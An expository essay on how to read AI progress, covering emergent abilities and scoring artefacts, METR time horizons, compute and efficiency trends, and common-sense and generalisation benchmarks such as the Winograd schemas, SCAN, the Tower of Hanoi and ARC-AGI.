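In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but small ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion weights.

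Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the scoring. The arithmetic tests gave credit only if the whole answer was right. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the same models' scores improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer.

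The same effect occurs in any task where every step has to be right. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* then completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Success on 50 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

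An improvement from 95 to 99 per cent on each step turns a system that nearly always fails the whole task into one that usually succeeds, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. The last column also suggests why time horizons might grow exponentially. The number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so if developers cut the error rate by the same fraction every year, the length of task a system can complete doubles at regular intervals, even if it gains no new ability. This fits a remark in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge each one needs.

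Real agents don't behave quite like this. If independent slips were the only cause of failure, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, but it was 27. METR's results for GPT-5 help explain the difference. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The consistent failures suggest missing abilities, or at least something more than bad luck on a long chain of steps. The calculation also leaves out agents' ability to notice and correct mistakes. Kwa and colleagues named better recovery from mistakes as one of the main reasons horizons had grown.

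Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden rise in scores needn't come from a sudden change in the model. Wei reasonably replied that a person who asks for a sum wants the right number and has no use for a nearly right one. All-or-nothing scoring often matches what people need, so abilities can become useful quite suddenly even if the model improved gradually.

FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly AI models can progress from solving few of a benchmark's problems to solving nearly all of them. When Epoch launched the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that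 its scores could no longer distinguish the best models.

The two scores are not strictly comparable, since Epoch had found errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But even if that share of the original 50 had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score would have been only about 9 per cent on the rest. The rise was real, but under Epoch's formula, steady progress could have produced it. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.4 (an invented but reasonable value), a model 7.4 points below its difficulty scores 5 per cent, and a model 7.4 points above it scores 95 per cent. At 15 points a year, the best models cover that distance in about 12 months. In earlier years, when they were further below the benchmark's difficulty, they would have seemed to make no progress.

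### Change in kind or change in budget

Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves can't settle it. The budget, at least, has clearly grown. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that the computation used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly as fast as hardware got cheaper, and about every six months since. Epoch later estimated that it was growing four- to fivefold a year for leading language models. This is the clearest break in any of the long-run series, but the series measures the computation developers used, not what their systems could do.

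Developers have also learnt to get more from each unit of computation. Estimates of how much more differ widely:

- Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI calculated in 2020 that training a network to AlexNet's standard on ImageNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months.
- For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14.
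- Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

If computation grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a developer can do each year what would have taken 13.5 times the previous year's computation with the previous year's methods. Measured in doublings, about 58 per cent of that growth comes from spending on computation and the rest from better methods.

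That division assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and combined the results with published estimates, but this accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the further gain that the group could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over earlier language networks grows with the amount of computation.

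If they are right, Franco and colleagues' question doesn't have a clear-cut answer. The transformer was a new mechanism, but on a small budget it would have been a fairly modest improvement. Much of the apparent improvement in methods was available only to people who could afford to use them on a large scale.

Spending on training has grown quickly and steadily since 2010, so that growth alone can't explain why scores began to rise faster in 2024. However, developers did change how they spent the money. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, argues that they could increase reward training unusually fast because it began as a small part of their budgets. It predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable share. If so, part of the recent rise is a one-off gain. Epoch's measure rose by a steady 14 points a year up to September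 2026, with no sign of the slowdown, but the forecast also covers 2027.

According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. These claims don't fully conflict, because a company's inputs also include researchers, data and the cost of running its models. But they can't both be right about most of the acceleration unless AI assistance counts as an input, and the redactions prevent outsiders from telling which is right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said only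 that AI was speeding up the company's research and that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. They come with complete instructions, a program can score them, and they don't depend on conversations or code that only an insider would know. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It also notes that its completion times for humans are those of someone new to the problem, such as a contractor. A person who already knows the project would often be faster.

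OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often agents succeed at work given to them by the company's own researchers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents in October therefore still failed more than half the time on tasks much shorter than the 16 hours at which METR's scale had already reached its limit. The rates also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to users.

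We can fit a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two figures for each month by assuming that the shorter tasks typically take about three hours and the longer ones just under six. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, which is well outside the range of the data. But Naam, who adjusts OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, and about nine minutes for similar data from Google. He calculates that 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

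Naam concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong about real work, and that the gap between the two is growing. The first claim is well supported if the charts are read as claims about ordinary jobs, though METR warns against reading them that way. The second is less certain. OpenAI points out that its researchers may have delegated different tasks as the agents improved. If people hand over harder work as models become able to do it, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. On the other hand, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

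There is even less evidence about work that requires judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Yet the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Two grades a year apart are too few to fit a trend, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

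## Have common sense and ambiguous language been solved?

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the machine-translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel illustrated this gap with the sentence "The box was in the pen." In his story, little John has been looking for his toy box and finds it there. If "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, everyone who knows English picks the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could do the same, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

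### What Bar-Hillel got right and wrong

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start the field, thought that anyone who could see enough words on either side of an ambiguous one could tell what it meant. Bar-Hillel began by objecting that this is true only of intelligent readers, who bring knowledge to the text. Here they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.

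Bar-Hillel then argued that a machine could not have such knowledge, because somebody would have to supply it with a "universal encyclopedia", which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". People also know more than anyone could write down. If you know that a room contains exactly eight chairs, you also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. You work such things out when you need them, and he knew of no serious scheme for making a machine do so.

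Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occurred, and he accepted that some scientific articles might contain none. His argument required only that they occur sometimes, because a human editor would then have to check the output. He also warned against being impressed by partial success. If a program settles 16 words of a 20-word sentence and leaves three possible translations for each of the other four, 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. He expected those last few words to take far more work than all the rest.

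Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, follow a similar ambiguity through four kinds of translation software. Their example is "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." These are worked illustrations, so they explain the methods but don't measure them:

- A rule-based system such as Systran, which looks at one sentence at a time, may well choose the bird.
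- An example-based system joins pieces of stored translations. It gets the meaning across in faulty French, provided that its store happens to include someone ducking away from a football.
- A statistical system has counted words in a large body of translated text, and prefers the movement because "football" is nearby.
- A language model weighs all the other words against one another, using the attention mechanism of the transformer.

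Although the statistical system uses only the neighbouring words, it does not prove Weaver right, because Bar-Hillel had already described a pair of sentences it could not translate correctly: "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." The words are the same, so a method that only registers which words occur together has to translate "pen" the same way in both. A transformer also takes account of word order, and its training text contains many sentences about which things people put inside others.

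Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world that the passage doesn't contain, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine. Language models acquire a good deal of it, including the rough sizes of objects, by predicting text that people wrote for other reasons. They can also draw the inference about the chairs without having stored it.

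Today's chatbots have no trouble with the box and the pen, but this is poor evidence because the example has been in print for more than sixty years. Less famous sentences make a better test. In 2023 Vivek Iyer, Pinzhen Chen and Alexandra Birch tried language models on sentences containing words that have many senses or are used in a rare one, which conventional neural translators often got wrong. With well-chosen examples or some extra training, the language models matched or beat the best existing systems in four of five language directions. Bar-Hillel's practical conclusion has held up better than his theoretical one. The organisers of machine translation's main annual contest subtitled their 2024 findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet."

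### McCarthy's logic and the frame problem

In November 1958, before Bar-Hillel published his argument, John McCarthy proposed a way to give machines everyday knowledge. *Programs with Common Sense*, his paper for a symposium in Teddington, England, described a program that would take in facts as statements in logic and deduce what to do. In his example, someone at a desk wants to get to the airport. The program is given the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. It should deduce that the first step is to walk to the car. McCarthy deliberately left out statements such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". Someone who knows 100 places in a county doesn't memorize a statement like that for each of the 4,950 pairs.

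Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". More seriously, he objected that a machine with millions of facts in memory would still have to pick out the few that mattered, and he doubted that any program could sort all the facts in the universe by their relevance to a given problem. McCarthy answered that the conceptual difficulties already appeared in small examples, and that once researchers had solved them there, they could easily make the examples more complex.

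One such difficulty did appear in a very small example in 1969, when McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in logic that one person could reach another by looking up a number and dialling it. The proof needed an extra assumption, that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking in the telephone book.

This is the frame problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving it gives it the new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged.

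With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts that might change, there are 100,000 combinations of an action and a fact. If each action changes five facts, 500 statements describe what changes and 99,500 describe what stays the same. Each additional action adds nearly 1,000 more statements about what stays the same.

Researchers wanted to replace all these axioms with one default rule, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they changed. This rule was hard to make precise. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case where someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. A program that assumes as few changes as possible should conclude that Fred dies. But it can find another story with equally few changes, in which the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and Fred lives.

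Raymond Reiter's solution used one statement for each fact, listing every action that can make it true or false. In the example above, this takes 1,000 statements instead of 100,000. It works only if someone can list all the causes of every change, which is possible for a warehouse or a puzzle but not for ordinary life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved. McCarthy was right that small examples reveal the difficulties, but wrong that adding complexity would then be easy, as the long effort to build Cyc by hand showed.

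Philosophers found a broader problem behind the technical one. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot can't check all its records after each movement, so it has to select those that might be relevant, and these depend on whether it is making tea or cleaning the cupboard. In a much more careful version of Bar-Hillel's 1958 objection, Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the situation would need further rules for when to apply them, and those would need more rules, without end.

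The frame problem in McCarthy and Hayes's form doesn't arise for language models, because they don't deduce conclusions from a list of statements. If someone in a story carries a red chair into the garden, a model will continue to call the chair red because objects in such stories usually keep their color when moved. Nobody writes rules of relevance for the models either, because training determines how much attention each earlier word gets. This is a practical answer to Bar-Hillel's question, but it doesn't guarantee that a model takes everything relevant into account.

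Models make mistakes about what an action changes. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o descriptions of a starting situation and a series of actions, then asked about the result. It correctly answered 89 to 97 per cent of the questions about stacked blocks, but 74 per cent of those about the overall state of a depot with trucks, hoists and crates. The researchers then called the model separately for each action and made it write out the complete situation every time. This raised the depot score to 95 per cent, but lowered the score on a puzzle about visiting places on a grid from 80 to 53 per cent.

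Writing everything out also brings back the old problem of scale. A situation with 1,000 facts and 20 actions would require 20,000 entries, nearly all of them recording that nothing changed. Indirect effects, like the spoon that moves with the cup, were especially hard for earlier models. In *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), GPT-4o solved none of the questions about them, and a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 18.4 per cent. Developers have replaced all these models several times since, so the scores show that the difficulty persisted after symbolic AI, but not how large it is now.

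### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed making a test out of sentences like Terry Winograd's about the protesters and the permit. He developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation and can get a long way by being evasive. Each item, called a Winograd schema, is a pair of sentences:

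- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The question is what "it" refers to. Changing one word changes the answer, so grammar alone can't determine it. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by word association. In one such example, some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, and a program only needs to know that pills don't get pregnant.

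The first contest, held in 2016, offered a prize of 25,000 dollars for a program that got 90 per cent right. The opening round had 60 questions about pronouns. The best program got 58 per cent right, compared with about 45 per cent expected from guessing. No program qualified for the second round, which was to use real schemas.

Language models then improved quickly on a published set of 273 schema sentences, on which people scored about 92 per cent. Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google wrote out each sentence twice, replacing the pronoun with a different candidate each time, such as "the trophy" and "the suitcase", and chose the version to which their language models gave the higher probability. This method scored 63.7 per cent in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7 per cent the next year. By the end of 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had reached 90.1 per cent with a model trained on thousands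 of similar problems, and in 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent without such training. Mind Matters (2020) still claimed in February of that year that advanced AI systems "hit brick walls" on such questions.

Critics replied that the test had flaws. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association after all. In one of them, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Trinh and Le's system got 84 per cent of these 37 right, but only 61 per cent of the others. OpenAI also found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, though the model's score was only slightly lower on the examples without overlap.

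In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed giving a model credit only when it gets both sentences of a pair right. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of the pairs and gives the same answer to both sentences in the rest. It gets one sentence right in each remaining pair, so its ordinary score is 60 + 20 = 80 per cent, although the crucial word changed its answer in only 60 per cent of the pairs. Without training on similar problems, the models they tested did no better than chance under this stricter scoring.

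These flaws inflated the early scores, but they don't account for the later ones. Sakaguchi's group had also written about 44,000 new problems and used a program to filter out those with associations that gave away the answer. People scored 94 per cent on this harder test, and the best models of 2019 scored between 59 and 79. GPT-4 reached 87.5 per cent in 2023. In a review that year called "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", Davis, Morgenstern, Gary Marcus and two colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that the machines had common sense.

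Two of the test's designers had given up the idea that a program could pass it only by understanding. That was a reasonable response to evidence about how programs passed it, but it is also the sort of retreat that makes enthusiasts complain about moving goalposts. Language models have solved the original cases, if we judge by results.

### Marcus and Davis's case

In their January 2025 essay *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus and Davis based their case on errors about the physical world and about people. An OpenAI preview model's output suggested that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, and the model confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. OpenAI's video generator Sora struggled to depict a person blowing out a candle. In a simulated company where agents were given 175 office tasks, the best model completed 24 per cent of them. One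 agent, unable to find the right colleague on the company's chat system, gave another user that colleague's name.

Marcus and Davis admitted that newer models no longer made the mistakes they had found in GPT-3 in 2020. They argued that developers can fix any one example, but "examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found." The examples are real, but they can't establish that conclusion, because a system whose error rate falls every year will also keep producing new errors for as long as people look for them. Telling the two possibilities apart requires a fixed set of unpublished questions and a human score for comparison.

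SimpleBench, which the makers of the video channel AI Explained introduced in 2024, comes fairly close. It contains over 200 multiple-choice questions about objects, time and social situations, many with misleading details. Nine people, a small sample, averaged 84 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 42 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76 per cent in November 2025. That rise is too large to attribute to patching individual examples, because most of the questions are private.

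Results on social understanding also changed once researchers looked at why models failed. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to standard puzzles about what people believe easily misled GPT-3.5. For example, it answered that a person looking at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" would expect chocolate. The next year James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints, but badly on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. It usually identified the hurtful remark but declined to conclude that the speaker didn't know it was hurtful. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it answered correctly.

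Models that have to judge from video have done much worse. In 2025 researchers at Meta showed models pairs of clips, one in which an object behaved normally and one in which it did something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen. People could almost always tell which was which, but most of the models scored close to chance. Much common sense about objects may be hard to learn from text, because writers rarely mention what everybody can see.

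Marcus and Davis also predicted that agents would not work well without major progress in common sense, which they said might require a very different approach to AI. Agents have since become much better without such a change, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed on more than half of its researchers' two- to four-hour tasks. The prediction therefore holds if "well" means that nobody has to check the work.

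### Language models in the Great Underground Empire

Zork, a text adventure that first appeared in 1977, is a good test of everyday reasoning over many steps. The player reads descriptions of places and types commands such as "open mailbox", collecting treasures from an underground empire and putting them in a trophy case. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had versions of ChatGPT 5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 play the commercial edition, Zork I, in six configurations with two prompts each. One prompt just named the game and asked for commands, while the other added advice from the original manual. A run ended when the character died, the model gave up, or the model had made 500 moves.

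The models averaged less than 10 per cent of the 350 possible points. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got about 75. The manual made no visible difference, and neither did extended thinking, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. ChatGPT repeatedly went back to a mailbox it had already emptied. Claude dropped its lantern to mark its way through a maze and later walked into a dark area without a light. In another game, Claude had to drop its treasures to squeeze up a chimney, so it arrived at the trophy case with nothing to put in it. It then went back through a trap door that had already locked behind it once, and was shut in the cellar again. Each step had a plausible reason, but Claude lost track of what its earlier actions had done. These failures resemble the trouble McCarthy and Hayes had in making a program conclude that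 a person still has a telephone after using the telephone book.

It is less clear how far the results support a general verdict. Gerrits tested no human players, and Zork is hard, with many ways to die. A run ended when the character died, with no restart, so one bad move could prevent the model from scoring any more points. Five runs for each setting are too few to show that the manual or extra thinking made no difference. The paper also reports 40 runs, although six configurations with two prompts and five runs each would make 60. The models could look back at the earlier conversation, but Gerrits gave them no map or notebook, which human players of such games often rely on. A better harness might have prevented some of the errors, and the companies have since released stronger models.

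On the other hand, walkthroughs of Zork have been on the internet for decades, so the models may have had help that a new human player would lack. Claude's output mentioned that the maze has a specific solution but did not give one. This suggests that a model can learn a fact from its training text and still fail to use it when it is needed, a problem close to the one Bar-Hillel asked McCarthy about in 1958.

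The gap has narrowed. Language models can interpret the pen, permit and trophy sentences and most new ones like them, which no earlier system could. They are less reliable at noticing unstated consequences, judging events from video, or keeping track of what they have changed across a hundred moves.

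## Do current systems cope with problems unlike their training?

In Zork, Claude failed to use facts it had. A much older criticism of neural networks is that they can't combine what they have learnt in new ways, except where training has already covered those combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called the missing property systematicity. Anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. By contrast, a traveller can learn one page of a phrase book and nothing else.

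The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued from this fact to the structure of the mind. If a thought has parts, as a sentence does, then anyone who has the parts "John", "loves" and "the girl", and knows how they fit together, can form both thoughts. A network might instead have one unit for John as the lover and another for John as the one loved. If its design connects these two units no more closely than it connects either to a unit for "has a handle", the network could learn about one without learning about the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that engineers could wire a network to manipulate symbols, but argued that the symbols would then explain the systematicity, and the network would only be the hardware they ran on.

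*Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma for connectionists, the defenders of neural networks. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if they explain it by building in a language of thought, they offer no alternative to one. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had never rejected structured representations and had often tried to build them into networks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism* objected that the argument itself was an invalid inference to the best explanation. Others offered networks that were supposed to be systematic, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether they were. The two sides had no agreed test, and a network may handle a new sentence only because it met every word in every position during training.

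### SCAN

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test made up of about 21,000 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They tested recurrent networks, which came before the transformer. When they picked the training commands at random, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the remaining ones right.

They then left out of the training set every command containing "jump", except "jump" on its own. The networks still saw "walk twice", "run twice" and thousands of other commands, but the best of them got only 1.2 per cent of the new jump commands right. In another test, the networks trained on commands that took up to 22 actions and then had to carry out longer ones. The best score was about 21 per cent. These networks behaved much as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted.

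In 2023 Lake and Baroni changed how they trained a standard transformer and got a very different result. The network trained on a long series of small invented languages, and in each one it had to work out new commands from a few examples. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorizing them did not help. On a new language of this kind, the network and people both gave the expected answer about 80 per cent of the time. With the same sort of training, the network got more than 99 per cent of SCAN's jump commands right but still failed the length test completely.

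An ordinary network can therefore be systematic if its training rewards that. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the network's design doesn't guarantee it. The failure on longer commands supports them, since the network was systematic only in the way it had been trained to be.

Language models managed the longer commands too, but people had to show them how to break the commands into parts. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a version of GPT-3 a prompt with 14 worked examples, which split commands into shorter ones and solved those first. The model then got at least 99 per cent right on every version of SCAN. With ordinary step-by-step examples it got 16 per cent.

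### The same problem in different words

Critics say the newer models match a problem to similar ones in their training text instead of reasoning about it. One way to test this is to change details that shouldn't matter. GSM-Symbolic, published in October 2024 by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 school word problems from a well-known collection into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, some of the small ones by several points. But GPT-4o only fell from 95.2 to 94.9 per cent, which is less than the standard error of about two points for a score near 95 on 100 questions (√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) = 0.022).

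The same researchers also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. With such remarks added, GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points and o1-preview's by 17.5. This is better evidence for pattern matching, because nearly every number in a school problem has a use. But pupils learn to expect that too, and the study didn't test people.

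Planning problems allow a stricter test, because a program can check every step. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University used 600 problems about rearranging stacks of three to five blocks. They made a disguised version of each problem by renaming the actions, such as changing "pick up" to "attack", while keeping the rules the same. A solver that works from the rules should do equally well on both versions. In 2024 the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of the plain problems, but no ordinary model solved more than about 5 per cent of the disguised ones. O1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. It solved 23.6 per cent of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves.

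The drop from over 60 per cent to 5 per cent suggests that the ordinary models relied on familiar words, though people would probably find the disguised problems harder too. Later models relied less on familiar words. In November 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues reported that GPT-5 solved about as many of 360 planning problems as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than it had for earlier models.

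*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) still describes language and reasoning models as fragile under small changes that people handle easily. This is the opinion of an August 2025 workshop, and the paper reports no new test of it.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known claim of this kind came from Apple in June 2025, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves,

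M(*n*) = 2 × M(*n* − 1) + 1, and M(1) = 1, so M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three discs and 1,023 with ten. The models did well with a few discs, but their success rate fell to zero by about ten. As the number of discs approached that level, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method in the prompt made little difference.

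Critics blamed the requirement to write out every move. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply that the models were limited to 64,000 word fragments, and that some outputs included a note that the list was being cut short. If a move takes about ten fragments, 13 discs need about 82,000, so no model could have listed every move. Ten discs need only about 10,000, so the limit can't explain the failures there. Small slips may explain some of them, because a model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete the 1,023 moves required without a mistake in only 36 per cent of attempts.

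Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. That shows they knew the method, but it is weak evidence of generalisation, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. His more damaging objection concerned the river-crossing puzzle, which is similar to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle that GPS solved. Apple had included cases with no solution and counted the models' answers to them as failures.

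Two later experiments help to separate these explanations. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer was very long, but the models still went wrong at around eight discs. The same models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the 20-disc tower, all 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They asked it for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers to each request. The failures therefore came mostly from carrying out a long procedure, and a suitable setup could prevent them, though Meyerson's group had supplied the procedure.

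Most published results on these tests are for models from 2025 or earlier. ARC-AGI is a better guide to 2026 models because its makers test new models as they are released.

### ARC-AGI, versions 1 and 2

François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, instead of how many skills it already has. Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. For example, the left-hand grid in each pair might contain several outlined boxes with dots in them, and the right-hand grid might be the same except that the box with the most dots is red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, but requires only basic ideas such as objects, counting and inside or outside. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds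 per task on average.

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the best program solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, and GPT-4o still solved about 5 per cent in 2024. That year several teams did much better with test-time training, in which a program adjusts its network's weights using a puzzle's examples before answering it. The foundation gives the top score as 53.5 per cent, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 55.5, the score of a team that kept its code private.

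In December 2024 the foundation tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public practice tasks. In 2026 the foundation verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Version 2 of the ARC-AGI benchmark appeared in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver must infer. People take about five minutes on each. The best reasoning models at first scored in the low single figures, and the winning entry in that year's contest got 24 per cent with a small model trained on artificially generated puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) singled out "refinement loops", in which a program proposes a solution, checks it and tries again.

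Four teams finished the 2026 contest above the foundation's 85 per cent target, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles. Her team's program ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to their press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

High scores from contest entries are only modest evidence of general reasoning, because people built the entries for this one type of puzzle. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for version 2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles for a program with no neural network. They measured this score themselves, and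 it leaves most of the puzzles unsolved, but it is higher than the leading language models scored when version 2 came out.

### Version 3

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys and objects do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

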